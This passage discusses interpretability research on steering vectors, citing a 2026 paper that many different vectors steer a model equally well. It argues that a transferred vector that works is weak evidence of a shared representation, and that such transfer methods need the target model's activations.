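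Successful steering is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it appears. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many quite different vectors change a model's behaviour equally well. If the output hardly depends on a direction in the residual stream, adding a large component in that direction to a steering vector makes little difference. A transferred vector that works could therefore differ greatly from the one the target model uses. The experiments covered two models and five traits, so it is unclear how large the effect is for others.

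Outsiders cannot use any of these methods on a closed model, because each needs activations from the target model to fit the map, place the anchors or train the translation. The model's owner could use them to check whether a direction found in Llama works in its own system, and would save the work of labelling examples or training a new autoencoder.
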